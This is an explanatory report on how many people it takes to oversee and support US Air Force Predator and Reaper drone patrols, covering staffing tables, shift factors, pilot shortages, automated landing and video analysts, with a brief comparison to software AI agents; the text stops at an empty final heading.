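# How much human oversight labor deployed autonomous systems require

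## What oversight labor is, and how many people one Reaper patrol needs

Oversight labor is paid human work supervising, helping, correcting or checking a machine that acts on its own some of the time. A person who watches delivery robots on a screen and guides one around a blocked sidewalk does oversight labor, and so does a programmer who reads the code an AI system wrote before anyone runs it. Support labor is paid human work that keeps the machine running, such as launching, repairing, cleaning and retrieving it. A mechanic who swaps a delivery robot's battery does support labor. Operators pay for both, and published staffing figures often combine them.

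The best documented case is military. The US Air Force flew the MQ-1 Predator for years and still flies its successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. Both carry cameras and missiles and have nobody on board. General Norton Schwartz, then the head of the service, objected to the word "unmanned" at a conference in Dubai in November 2009. Schwartz said the aircraft were "very manpower-intensive" and that the Air Force would call them remotely piloted aircraft from then on, according to AIN's *USAF chief outlines UAVs' manpower needs*. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who had run Air Force intelligence and surveillance, writes in *Consolidating the Revolution* (2017) that the name changed because people who heard the older term concluded that the aircraft operated with total autonomy, when in fact they "demand a tremendous amount of human interaction".

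### Overseers on duty and overseers on the payroll

Oversight labor can be measured as the number of machines per human overseer on duty (the on-duty ratio) or per human overseer employed across all shifts (the payroll ratio). Suppose one supervisor at a time watches ten vehicles around the clock, and the company employs five people to keep that position filled through nights, weekends, holidays and sick leave. The on-duty ratio is ten and the payroll ratio is two. The number of employees needed to keep one position filled at all hours, here five, is the shift factor. An operator could accurately report either ratio, so readers need to know which one a figure refers to.

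The maximum on-duty ratio depends partly on the request rate, which is the number of requests for human help a machine sends per hour, mile or task. Fan-out is researchers' term for the number of machines one person can supervise without performance falling below a set level. A supervisor can also appear to handle many machines by no longer looking closely at any of them. The stricter term "meaningful oversight" therefore means oversight by a person with the time, information, skill and authority to notice an error and stop it.

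### How a patrol flies

The Air Force counts its Predator and Reaper operations in combat lines, each of which is one aircraft kept over a target area around the clock. Older sources call a combat line an orbit or a combat air patrol (CAP). According to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, one line takes about four aircraft, generally three in the theater of war and one at home for training.

*Flying the RPA mission*, Clausen's Air Force account of a single flight, follows the aircraft from crew to crew. A launch and recovery element, the crews and maintainers at an airfield near the area of operations, starts the engine, powers up the satellite terminal and flies the take-off over a direct radio link. Once the aircraft has climbed high enough, this crew hands control by satellite to a mission control element, the crews in the United States who fly the mission. A pilot flies the aircraft, a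 sensor operator works the camera turret, and a mission intelligence coordinator updates them both on weather, terrain and threats. At other sites, imagery analysts watch the live video. Their job is called exploitation, which means turning the video and signals an aircraft collects into usable intelligence. Shifts rotate through all these posts while the aircraft is in the air. The crew in the United States then flies it back toward the base, and the airfield crew lands it.

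A patrol needs two sets of pilots because of the delay in controlling the aircraft by satellite. The relay satellites are about 22,000 miles up, so a signal takes roughly 540 milliseconds to go from a ground station to the aircraft and back. That is too long for a person landing an aircraft by hand, according to *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute.

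The same brief gives the figures needed to calculate both ratios for a Reaper. During a mission, at least two pilots are on duty for the one aircraft on station. One flies it from the United States, and the other stands by at the airfield in case it has to land early or a replacement has to take off. Counting only pilots, the on-duty ratio is therefore one aircraft to two people. The payroll for that aircraft includes 13 pilots, ten in mission control and three at the airfield, and 13 sensor operators. Filling one pilot's seat in the United States takes ten pilots because duty hours are limited and crews need rest. The payroll ratio also depends on which aircraft are counted. Dividing the 13 pilots among all four aircraft in the line, instead of counting only the one in the air, gives 3.25 pilots per aircraft.

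Much of the work happens before the engine starts. Planners find crews, ground stations and a launch site, analysts brief the crew on the terrain and the armed groups in it, and forecasters check the weather, which affects these aircraft more than it affects a fighter or an airliner (Clausen, *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*). People from more than 30 Air Force career fields operate or maintain the fleet.

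### The published totals

Several people and organizations have given figures for how many people one patrol needs. At the Dubai conference, Schwartz showed a chart of the staffing per orbit. Major Richard Johnson, an Air Force spokesman, discussed a figure in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. That item is undated, but its figure is close to the 168 that the newspaper company McClatchy got from the Air Force around the start of 2012, according to an extract that Grumble (2012) posted on an airline pilots' forum. The Guardian's 2015 graphic, *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area*, breaks the staff down by job. The latest official total appears to be in the U.S. Air Force's photo caption to *Piecing the puzzle together*, an article that MilitarySpot's 2016 reprint dates to March 16, 2016. CSIS, which is outside the government, made a later count.

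| Source of the figure | Date | Launch and recovery | Mission control | Exploitation | Total for one combat line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Schwartz, in AIN | November 2009 | no breakdown | no breakdown | no breakdown | 189 |
| Major Johnson, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | undated, probably about 2012 | no breakdown | no breakdown | no breakdown | about 170 |
| The Guardian | 2015 | 63 | 54 | 95 | 212 (sum of its parts) |
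| U.S. Air Force | March 2016 | no breakdown | no breakdown | no breakdown | nearly 200 |
| CSIS | 2021 | 59 | 49 | left out | 108 |

The widest gap, between 212 and 108 people, is also the easiest to explain, because 95 of the 104 additional people are exploitation staff, whom CSIS leaves out. The two sources nearly agree on mission control and the airfield, with 117 people against 108. CSIS excludes the analysts because its brief compares aircraft with and without pilots on board, and the same camera flown for the same hours produces the same video to analyze in either case. The analysts don't affect the difference between the two kinds of aircraft, but they do add to the number of people one patrol needs. General Atomics, which makes the Predator, helped pay for the CSIS brief, and leaving out the analysts makes its product appear to need fewer people, although the brief states the exclusion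 openly.

The gap between about 170 and 212 is harder to explain. The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, printed an Air Force staffing chart in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). According to Time, the chart shows 76 maintainers and 52 exploitation staff for a Predator patrol. The Guardian's graphic lists 77 maintainers across its three groups and 43 more exploitation staff than the chart. That increase is enough to account for the whole gap, so the Air Force may have assigned more analysts by 2015. But the graphic also lists 39 people under "leadership", 23 of them in exploitation. Without those 39 the total is 173, so the earlier count may have left out managers. The published numbers are consistent with both explanations.

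Other differences matter less. Air Force colonel Bradley Hoagland's *Manning the Next Unmanned Air Force* (2013) reports that each patrol then had eight aircrews and that the service wanted ten by 2017. Two more crews would add only two pilots and two sensor operators to a total near 200. AIN describes the oldest figure, 189, as "support personnel", so it is unclear whether Schwartz's chart included the pilots.

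All of these figures are better read as staffing requirements than as counts of people actually in the jobs. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sixty-Five CAPs for 55*, General Larry Spencer, then Air Force vice chief of staff, admitted that the service had for years flown 65 patrols with the resources for 55, partly by having 40 percent of its instructors fly real missions as well as teach. If those resources were spread evenly, each patrol had about 85 percent of its intended staffing. In September 2019, 20 percent of authorized pilot positions and 28 percent of authorized sensor operator positions were still vacant, according to CSIS.

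Pilots and sensor operators are a minority of the staff in all three counts. Time puts them at less than 15 percent in the Defense Science Board's chart, and The Guardian's breakdown has 28 out of 212 people, or 13 percent. They make up 24 percent in the CSIS count, but only because it leaves out the analysts. The 77 maintainers in The Guardian's graphic do support labor. The pilots, sensor operators and ten mission coordinators direct or watch the aircraft, and whether the analysts belong with them depends on whether reviewing what the aircraft records counts as overseeing it.

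### What has changed since 2016

The totals predate some of the Reaper's automation. Reapers in Afghanistan needed pilots within radio range for take-off and landing, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. It reports that new equipment automates both and lets a distant crew control them by satellite, so the airfield needs fewer people. One operator can also now control up to three of the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*.

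How much labor this saves is uncertain because the Air Force does not appear to have published a new total. CSIS estimated in 2021 that automatic take-off and landing, together with remote taxiing, could remove the pilots and sensor operators, six people out of 108, from the airfield. The maintainers, more than half of the CSIS count, would stay because someone has to repair an aircraft where it lands. Letting one operator fly three aircraft could save more if crews did it routinely on combat missions, but in 2021 the Air Force still required one pilot and one sensor operator for each aircraft.

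The fleet had also shrunk to roughly 135 Reapers by May 2026, after 24 losses in the US air campaign against Iran, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the MVP of Epic Fury* (2026). Lieutenant General David Tabor told senators that the service could still fill 56 combat lines worldwide, according to *Cramer Emphasizes Importance of ISR, Counter-UAS Capabilities*, from Senator Cramer's office. At four aircraft each, 56 lines would need 224 Reapers, so the old template no longer describes how the Air Force equips a line and may not describe how it staffs one. If the 2016 staffing figure still held, 56 lines would occupy about 11,000 people. CSIS's narrower count would put the total at about 6,000.

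### Why the staffing was so high

The Defense Science Board traced much of the staffing to how the aircraft were developed and fielded. Engineers had built them as remotely operated prototypes to show what such an aircraft could do. They worked mainly on the airframe, less on the control station, and gave little thought to which of the crew's mental tasks a computer could take over. When the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created urgent demand, the Pentagon sent development models into combat before they had completed formal operational testing. Troops found new uses for them, such as following the people who planted roadside bombs back to the bomb maker or, once the aircraft carried missiles, striking a target they were watching without waiting for a second aircraft. The Board observed that autonomous systems tend to be brittle in uses their designers did not plan for, and that the usual response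 was to add people to work around the limitations.

The speed of the expansion makes this plausible. Deptula recounts that in 2001 the Pentagon planned to have 290 unmanned aircraft of all kinds by 2010. By the end of 2010 it had more than 7,000. Most were small, but more than 250 were Predators, Reapers or the Army's similar Gray Eagles. Air Force patrols grew from five in 2004 to 65 in 2014, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015). Deptula adds that the armed services never worked out doctrine, organization and staffing together, and that some of their decisions served their own budgets.

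The Board called unplanned use only "one of the reasons", and institutional habit was probably another. According to CSIS, the Air Force stated in 2009 that staffing models for crewed aircraft also applied to remotely piloted ones, and it built its squadrons accordingly. The Army's Gray Eagle, by contrast, takes off and lands automatically, and its operator directs it by pointing and clicking instead of with a stick and throttle. The Army also lets enlisted soldiers fly it, whereas the Air Force required officers for its Predators and Reapers. So some of the Air Force's staffing requirement came from its choices about who should do the work and how, and the technology of the day would have allowed different choices.

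The Board expected more autonomy to reduce the number of people needed. It thought one operator could manage several aircraft if computers handled take-off, landing and navigation between waypoints, and that self-monitoring equipment would reduce maintenance. It also warned against the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the work.

The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a larger Air Force aircraft used for unarmed high-altitude surveillance, lends some support to that warning. It flies under autonomous control, while the Predator and Reaper do not, as AIN notes. Yet a Global Hawk patrol needed more people than a Reaper patrol, about 260, including some 160 imagery analysts, according to Major Johnson's figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine. CSIS also cites a reported 15 crews per patrol in mission control, compared with ten for the Reaper. Johnson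 cautioned that the aircraft differ too much for a direct comparison because a Global Hawk collects far more data. That is a fair objection to ranking them by efficiency, but it also shows how work can move from flying the aircraft to analyzing what it collects.

The large staff behind a remotely piloted aircraft supports many hours of flying, so its size alone doesn't show that taking the pilot out of the cockpit was wasteful. McClatchy's 2012 report compared the 168 people behind a Predator with fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter, but the Predator figure covers 24 hours aloft and the F-16 figure covers a single mission. CSIS compared costs and found that the Air Force spent about as much on personnel per Reaper as per F-22 fighter. Per flying hour, it spent considerably less on the Reaper than on crewed surveillance aircraft, because a Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours a year at its peak and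 most crewed surveillance types flew between 400 and 800.

### How far the case applies to autonomous systems

A Reaper is a poor proxy for a machine that makes its own decisions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, described the crews as physically flying each Predator and Reaper. He wanted one pilot in charge of a fleet of small, largely autonomous aircraft, with a human still deciding on strikes. In driverless-car terms, the Reaper crews' work is closer to remote driving, in which a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle, than to remote assistance, in which the person answers a question or suggests a path while the vehicle drives itself. A good part of the 170 to 210 people per patrol therefore did work that a more autonomous aircraft would do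 itself, and the total doesn't show how quickly staffing needs would fall as autonomy increased.

The comparison is even looser for AI systems that exist only as software. A software agent needs no runway crew or engine mechanics, so the largest group of Predator patrol staff in the Board's chart has no close counterpart. A combat line is also a fixed unit, one aircraft in one place for 24 hours, whereas a company can start a thousand copies of an agent in the morning and stop them by noon, so "people per machine" is nearly meaningless without stating how much work each copy does. And a patrol that can end in a missile strike justifies more oversight than most office tasks do.

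Some of the causes also apply to other systems. Any service that promises a human at all hours needs several people for each seat to cover the shifts. When people must read or watch a machine's output, more output requires more people, even if the machine produces it unaided. And an organization that uses an unfinished system for something its designers never planned will probably hire people to cover the gaps, as the Air Force did.

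## Pilots, launch crews and maintainers

The Air Force plans on ten pilots for each combat line, which keeps one pilot at the controls in the United States at all times. Covering that position around the clock all year takes about five of them. The Air Force needs the others because pilots spend much of their working time away from the controls.

### The shift factor

A year has 8,760 hours. If a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them after weekends, holidays, leave and sick days, keeping one seat filled at all times takes about five people (8,760 ÷ 1,700). The Air Force has used a similar working year. A 2018 assessment at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the main base for Reaper crews, estimated that personnel lost 20,714 hours a year getting medical care and equated this to losing 11.5 people. That implies about 1,800 working hours per person, or 4.9 people per continuously filled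 seat. The assessment appears in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress.

Five people can staff a post around the clock if they have no other duties, as with guards at a gate, but Reaper pilots have a good deal of other work. In January 2015, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James and General Mark Welsh, then the chief of staff, said these pilots were flying 900 to 1,100 hours a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At that rate, covering all 8,760 hours in a year takes eight to ten pilots per seat. The Air Force's standard, or crew ratio, is ten crews per combat line. With exactly ten, each pilot would fly 876 hours a year, about half of a normal working year.

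Pilots spend the rest of their time attending briefings, training to stay qualified and to fly new kinds of missions, taking the military courses required for promotion, and doing administrative jobs for the squadron. They also take leave and must rest before any flight. GAO's *Air Force* (2014), an earlier audit of the same workforce, cites Air Force surveys in which more than 57 percent of respondents worked over 50 hours a week. A pilot who works 50 hours a week for 48 weeks and flies 900 hours is at the controls for less than 40 percent of that time.

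That is still a lot of flying by Air Force standards. Pilots of crewed aircraft logged 200 to 300 hours a year, according to James and Welsh. Reaper squadrons flew combat missions every day, which left few hours for training. One unit that GAO examined flew about 19,600 combat hours in fiscal year 2013 and only 940 training hours.

The close match between flying hours and the ten-to-one standard is partly a coincidence, because squadrons didn't have ten pilots per line in those years. GAO reported ratios between 7 and 8.5, with occasional drops to six. Seven pilots covering all 8,760 hours in a year would each have flown about 1,250 hours, more than James and Welsh reported. Lines were probably not in the air at every hour. The Predator and Reaper fleet flew 385,000 hours in fiscal year 2017, according to CSIS. Spread over the Pentagon's 2015 target of 60 lines, that is about 6,400 hours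 per line, or about 900 hours for each of seven pilots. This estimate is rough because it mixes years and includes training flights, but it fits the reported hours and ratios.

### How the Air Force arrived at ten

The Air Force originally based the ratio on the experience of squadron commanders. Officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought ten was too many, so the Air Force's manpower agency studied Predator squadrons in 2008 and recommended nine. The Air Force kept ten and applied the same number to the Reaper without studying Reaper squadrons, because it considered their needs similar.

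GAO concluded in 2014 that the ratio was probably too low. The manpower agency had counted the time pilots spent on missions but left out launching and landing the aircraft, flight-safety evaluations and the work of a commander's support staff. Headquarters officials agreed that the ratio should probably rise, but they told GAO that updating it had not been a top priority. The Air Force warned in its own instructions that combat capability and flight safety suffer when a ratio falls too low, but it had never set a minimum below which commanders should stop accepting missions.

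The crew ratio also covers only part of the pilot workforce. At 13 pilots per line, including the three at the airfield, 65 lines need 845 pilots. The Air Force calculated that it needed 1,600 to 1,650, or about 25 per line, because it also wanted pilots to serve as instructors, commanders and headquarters staff. Keeping one seat filled therefore takes five people if they only staff it, ten if they also train and rest, and about 25 if the count includes everyone who has to be a qualified pilot for the system to keep working.

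### The shortage around 2015

By early 2015 the Air Force was losing drone pilots faster than it could train them. Welsh said that January that it needed to train 300 a year but trained only about 180, and lost 240 to normal attrition. At those rates, the workforce shrank by about 60 pilots a year.

The shortage grew worse because squadrons that lacked pilots took them from the training units, which then produced fewer new pilots. In April 2015 Welsh said that the training units had 62 percent of their staff and that half of the instructors "are flying operational missions every day, not training students," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If both figures describe instructors, less than a third of the planned instructors were teaching students. New pilots take about a year to train, so even a sudden increase in recruits would not have eased the shortage quickly.

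The remaining crews worked longer. James described 13- to 14-hour shifts six days in a row. Officials told GAO that the Air Force had tried to refuse some patrol requests because they would push crew ratios too low, but that the Joint Staff, which settles disputes between field commanders and the services, had overruled some of the refusals. In March 2015 General Spencer said that in an internal survey, about 70 percent of the pilots trained only for drones did not plan to stay after their current terms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Looming RPA Operator Crisis*.

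Long hours and changing shifts also affected the crews' alertness. For its 2020 audit, GAO held 14 focus groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. Participants in 12 of the groups said it was hard to get enough sleep. Their shifts changed every five to eight weeks. Specialists at Creech recommended keeping people on one schedule for three to four months so their bodies could adjust. One participant described an internal survey in which people on night shifts slept three or four hours and then flew combat missions for eight to twelve hours.

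Air Force rules require crew members to report interrupted rest and stop flying until they have recovered. Health officials at one base told GAO that crews often misreported how much rest they got. Participants in one focus group agreed, saying they didn't want colleagues to have to take over their work. The rule is hard to follow when a squadron has no spare crew. The focus groups don't represent all crews, and they provide more evidence of fatigue than of mistakes. But they suggest that even when every shift is filled, crew members can be too tired to supervise well.

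### Bonuses, fewer patrols and time away from combat

The Air Force first responded by offering more money. James approved an increase in monthly incentive pay from $650 to $1,500 and a $15,000 retention bonus, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2016). GAO reported that by fiscal year 2017 pilots could get a bonus of $35,000 a year.

In April 2015 Defense Secretary Ashton Carter cut the Air Force's target from 65 lines to 60. The Pentagon also turned to the Army for 16 patrols and to contractors for another ten, so some of the Air Force's relief came from moving work elsewhere.

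James also assigned 80 new graduates of ordinary pilot training to drones for one tour each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The RPA Fix*. This was an expensive way to staff drones. Air Force officials estimated that this stage of training cost an average of $557,000 for a pilot of crewed aircraft and $65,000 for a drone pilot, and the graduates would leave for other aircraft after their tour.

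In December 2015, Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's combat squadrons, proposed a longer-term plan. It asked for $3 billion over five years to double the number of pilots and sensor operators and buy 75 more Reapers. It also wanted crews to have one day of training or recovery for every two days of combat. In January 2017 the Air Force approved a "combat-to-dwell" policy based on this principle. A unit would either fly combat missions or train, rather than do both at once. The Air Force planned to apply the policy fully by 2024.

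Such a policy raises the shift factor. Crews that spend a third of their duty days away from combat can cover only two-thirds as many patrols, so the same patrols require 50 percent more crews. If squadrons had been using all ten crews for combat, they would need 15. The actual increase depends on how much training time the old ratio already included, but the Air Force's requirement for drone pilots did rise by about 74 percent between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, according to GAO.

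Hiring did not keep up with the larger requirement. In August 2015 the Air Force had 908 pilots for 1,168 funded positions, a gap of 22 percent. By September 2019 it had added 412 pilots, but 332 positions were empty, up from 260, and the gap was still 20 percent. The vacancy rate for sensor operators had risen from below 10 percent in fiscal year 2016 to 28 percent.

GAO also found that the shortage of instructors had returned. In September 2019, the main Reaper training unit, at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, had filled 75 percent of its pilot instructor positions and 58 percent of its sensor operator instructor positions. The shortage was worse than those percentages suggest, because the Air Force had calculated the number of positions from a 49-day course that had since grown to 83 days. Contractors taught 53 percent of the curriculum, military instructors taught 27 percent, and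 the remaining 20 percent went untaught.

The bonuses probably helped retain pilots. Between 47 and 63 percent of eligible drone-only pilots accepted one each year from 2016 to 2019, although only about 30 percent had said in the 2015 survey that they would stay. Some who declined may also have stayed. Among sensor operators finishing their first term, re-enlistment rose from 42 percent in fiscal year 2017 to 64 percent by May 2019, after the Air Force introduced special pay for them. The Air Force was competing with contractors who, according to a leader at one base, paid two to four times as much.

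By May 2024, Air Force officials considered the shortage over because high retention had given them enough crews, according to the follow-up notes on GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They also said they now had enough instructors because the number of crews needing training had changed. These are the Air Force's own assessments and don't include vacancy rates, and GAO was still monitoring whether crews were getting their time away from combat. The Air Force does not appear to have published comparable staffing figures in 2025 or 2026. In 2025, the first pilots who had flown only drones became eligible for the Air Force's highest pilot rating, which requires 15 years of service, according to Creech Air Force Base's *18X hits major milestone*.

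The shortage is weak evidence that drone patrols always need so many people. In *Building a Healthy MQ-1/9 RPA Pilot Community*, a study for the research institute RAND, Terry, Hardison and colleagues (2018) traced much of the pilots' stress to poor career planning in a new and fast-growing field. A fleet that grew more slowly would have had time to train its crews, but it would still have needed about ten pilots per line.

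### Why landing needed a local crew

The three additional crews per line work at the airfield in a ground-based cockpit called a ground control station. A crew of one pilot and one sensor operator stands by there throughout a mission, which may last 16 hours or more. Three crews can cover this in eight-hour shifts if nobody takes a day off.

That is possible for a few months at a time. In its 2015 overhaul plan, the Air Force wanted to limit launch and recovery deployments to six months in every 18. Each deployed position would then need three people taking turns, so keeping three pilots at an airfield would require nine. The six who are not deployed can fly from the United States, so they are not necessarily additional employees.

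The Air Force accepted this arrangement because of the half-second delay in the satellite link. A pilot landing by hand makes constant small corrections and judges each one by its effect. Over a satellite, the picture of the runway is about a quarter of a second old when it arrives, and the correction takes another quarter of a second to reach the aircraft. The fiber-optic cable between the control room and the satellite station adds further delay. By the time the correction arrives, the error may have grown or disappeared, so the pilot can easily overcorrect. The pilot has time to recover from a late correction high above the ground, but may not a few feet above the runway.

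Splitting the work between two sites still reduced the number of people overseas, since only the launch crews and maintainers had to deploy. It also let the Air Force launch from another airfield when the weather was bad, without moving the crews in the United States.

CSIS suggested shortening the delay by using satellites in low orbit, some with advertised round trips of 20 milliseconds, or by placing control rooms nearer the satellite stations. The Air Force has pursued automation. The delay matters much less if the autopilot makes the small corrections, because the distant crew then only has to supervise.

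### What automatic takeoff and landing saves

The Air Force demonstrated the system, called Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability, in July 2021. A crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada took control of a Reaper at Creech, about 56 miles away, and flew it by satellite to a base in New Mexico, where it landed, taxied and took off again before returning. The next day the crew did the same at another New Mexico base, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* (2021). Previously, a Reaper had to taxi along the runway first so that the crew could mark reference points for the autopilot. In these tests the crew marked the points from imagery on one day and with the aircraft's targeting camera on the other, so a Reaper could land at an airfield where none had been before. The squadron deliberately chose pilots and sensor operators who had never launched or landed a Reaper.

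By 2023 the system was part of basic training. That July, students landed two Reapers by satellite at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. All students at Holloman were learning the procedure in a simulator, and the unit planned to extend it to live flights. A human crew still had to watch each take-off and landing. *SLR*, an undated Air Force article by Munguia, describes the change as still under way, with local crews still in use and no date for ending manual landings.

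If the change were complete, a line would need one pilot on duty instead of two. In CSIS's staffing count, however, the number of pilots employed would fall only from 13 to 10, and the whole staff from 108 to 102, a cut of less than 6 percent. The saving could be smaller still, because crews in the United States would take over the taxiing, the landings and perhaps some of the standby duty.

The other 53 people at the airfield, most of them maintainers, would still have to refuel, arm, inspect and repair the aircraft. The maintainers also take over part of the launch crew's job. Munguia explains that they use a portable control station to start the aircraft, then hand it over to the remote crew.

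The Air Force has reported much larger savings in exercises. A Reaper deployment used to take about 55 maintainers plus ground control stations and antennas, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, while the team at Grand Forks had ten maintainers and a pallet and a half of equipment. But that exercise lasted 11 days and involved two aircraft at an established American base, where the team borrowed towing tractors and other ground equipment. Two of the team's electronics technicians had also trained to do other specialists' work. The exercise shows that a small team can receive and relaunch a Reaper for a short time, but it didn't test whether ten people could keep a patrol in the air for months, when engines need servicing and parts wear out.

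Maintenance staffing may fall for other reasons. CSIS recommends using data from the aircraft to predict which parts will fail, and designing future aircraft so that robots can do routine servicing. It expects that operators will rarely maintain cheap, uncrewed machines to a lower standard, even though a breakdown would hurt nobody on board, because many of these machines do work as important as their crewed counterparts do and need similar reliability. The same limit on staffing cuts applies to other driverless machines, including robotaxis, which need people at depots and on the roadside.

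### Comparison with crewed aircraft

Crewed aircraft need large ground staffs too. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2021) estimated how many military personnel each major type of Air Force aircraft requires, using a standard squadron of 12 aircraft. The estimate includes the squadron itself, the units that support it and a share of the Air Force's administration.

| Aircraft | Military personnel per 12 aircraft | Personnel per aircraft | Annual operating and support cost per 12 aircraft |
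|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | 1,020 | 85 | $220 million |
| F-16 fighter | 1,260 | 105 | $270 million |
| RQ-4 Global Hawk | 1,600 | 133 | $430 million |
| C-130 transport | 2,180 | 182 | $440 million |
| F-22 fighter | 2,410 | 201 | $620 million |

The Reaper needs the fewest people of the 16 aircraft types CBO lists, but only 19 percent fewer than the F-16. The two aircraft differ in many ways besides where the pilot sits, so the 19 percent doesn't measure the effect of removing the cockpit. The Global Hawk, which also has no cockpit, needs more people than the F-16.

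CBO's figures also help check CSIS's staffing count, which matters because the Reaper's maker helped pay for the CSIS study. CBO assigns 380 of the 1,020 people directly to the squadron. At four aircraft per line, that is about 127 people per line, reasonably close to CSIS's 108. Supporting units and administration raise CBO's figure to 340 per line, which still leaves out civilians, contractors and, according to CSIS, the staff who analyze the aircraft's video.

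The two organizations differ more on the F-22. CBO counted more than twice as many people for the fighter as for the Reaper, but CSIS found similar personnel spending on each. Some of the gap may arise because CSIS averaged spending from 2010 to 2017 and included civilians, while CBO estimated military personnel from the 2021 budget request. CSIS's study had industry support but was less favorable to the Reaper on this measure than CBO's independent one, so the funding is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

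The Reaper's advantage is clearer when staffing is measured per flying hour. An F-16 with a staff of 105 would have to fly about 1,850 hours a year, or five hours every day, to need as few people per hour as a Reaper did at its peak of almost 1,500 hours a year. Crewed surveillance aircraft are a fairer comparison because they do similar work. Most flew far less than the Reaper, but the MC-12, a small crewed aircraft, flew more than 1,500 hours a year for a few years, according to CSIS. High use therefore depends partly on how hard an air force chooses to work its aircraft and crews, and the Reaper's low staffing per hour comes from years when its pilots were overworked.

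CBO compared the lifetime costs of the Global Hawk and the Navy's P-8, a crewed patrol jet. The Global Hawk's recurring costs were about $18,700 per flying hour, against a projected $29,900 for the P-8, according to Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021). This 38 percent saving covers all recurring costs, not just labor. Including the purchase price reduces the saving to 17 percent, according to CBO's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*. A Global Hawk costs less to buy than a P-8, but CBO expects it to have a shorter life, so its purchase price is spread over fewer flying hours. Between 1994 and 2019, the Global Hawk fleet lost aircraft at a rate of 23 per million flying hours, while the Navy had lost no P-8s.

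## Analysts who watch what the aircraft records

More people study a Reaper's video than fly the aircraft. A 2011 Air Force staffing list assigns 84 people to exploitation for each combat line, more than it assigns to either mission control or the airfield. The list appears in *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), a RAND study by Menthe, Cordova and colleagues on how the Air Force could keep up with the video it collects.

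### One hour of video

The aircraft's video travels by satellite, within seconds, to one of about a dozen sites in an intelligence network called the Distributed Common Ground System. An imagery analyst there watches it continuously. The Air Force requires someone to watch every live screen, so this analyst can't stop to read or write messages. A second person types what the analyst sees into chat rooms that the drone's crew and the ground unit it supports can read. Analysts often have a dozen of these rooms open at once. A supervisor oversees the work. The official crew for this work is seven people, but RAND found that most shifts had three or four, and at a site in Indiana one commander covered four missions.

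Units that support special operations divide the work a little differently, according to analysts who spoke to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. One person watches, a "screener" decides whether an observation should go into the chat, and a third checks the picture against maps and other data. The mission intelligence coordinator, who usually sits at the same base as the pilot, makes sure the crew doesn't miss anything important in the chat. When the analysts are unsure, they can message the coordinator privately first. One analyst, a contractor, said it is hard to retract a suspicion once the crew has read it.

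Very little happens in most hours. The analysts estimated that they spent 80 to 85 percent of their time on this kind of long-term surveillance. They worked shifts of up to 12 hours and had to find a colleague to watch the screen before going to the bathroom. Staff often paste the chat text into a written report. RAND found that people outside the network generally received the reports but not the video.

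Exploitation takes as much labor in quiet hours as in busy ones. If each of the 84 exploitation employees works 1,700 hours a year, the Air Force pays for about 16 hours of their work for every hour in the year. The 30 who analyze video account for about six of those hours.

In 2018, Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, then head of Air Force training, said it took about ten people to operate one drone at any given time, compared with about 1.5 per aircraft in crewed aviation (Pawlyk, 2018, *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs*). He did not specify their roles, but a crew of two in the United States, two more on standby at the airfield, one coordinator and three to seven exploitation staff would total eight to twelve.

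### How many people do this work

| Source | Aircraft | Exploitation staff per patrol | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, appendix | drones in general | 19 | analysts only |
| Air Force chart in the Board's report, as read by Time | Predator | 52 | none |
| RAND | Predator or Reaper | 84 | 30 video, 23 signals, 14 maintenance, 17 other |
| The Guardian | Predator or Reaper | 95 | 30 video, 12 signals, 16 weapons tactics, 14 maintenance, 23 leadership |
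| Air Force chart in the Board's report, as read by Time | Global Hawk | 96 | none |
| Major Johnson, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | Global Hawk | about 160 | imagery analysts, out of about 260 people in all |

The Predator and Reaper figures differ mainly because they cover different jobs. RAND's video and signals analysts total 53, close to the 52 in the Air Force chart. The chart shows 76 maintainers, and RAND lists 75 across the airfield, mission control and exploitation. The chart therefore probably counts exploitation technicians as maintainers and leaves out office staff and managers. If so, the apparent rise from 52 people in 2012 to 95 in 2015 was mostly a change in what was counted, since the Air Force's list already had 84 in 2011.

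The Board's figure of 19 is probably closer to the crews that actually worked. With a shift factor of five employees per seat, 19 people can fill about four seats, which fits the crews of three or four that RAND described. Thirty people can fill the official seven seats if each seat takes a little over four employees.

A separate figure supports the higher totals. RAND estimated that the Air Force had about 4,750 exploitation staff dedicated to its drones in fiscal year 2011. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that the Air Force was flying more than 50 drones around the clock at the time, and the Defense Science Board put the number of patrols at 57. These figures imply 83 to 95 people per patrol. The average for Predators and Reapers alone may have been lower, because the estimate covers all Air Force drones, including Global Hawks, which need more analysts.

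RAND's list and CSIS's 2021 count both give 49 for mission control and 59 for the airfield, so the staffing CSIS published probably dates from about 2011.

### Why better sensors add work

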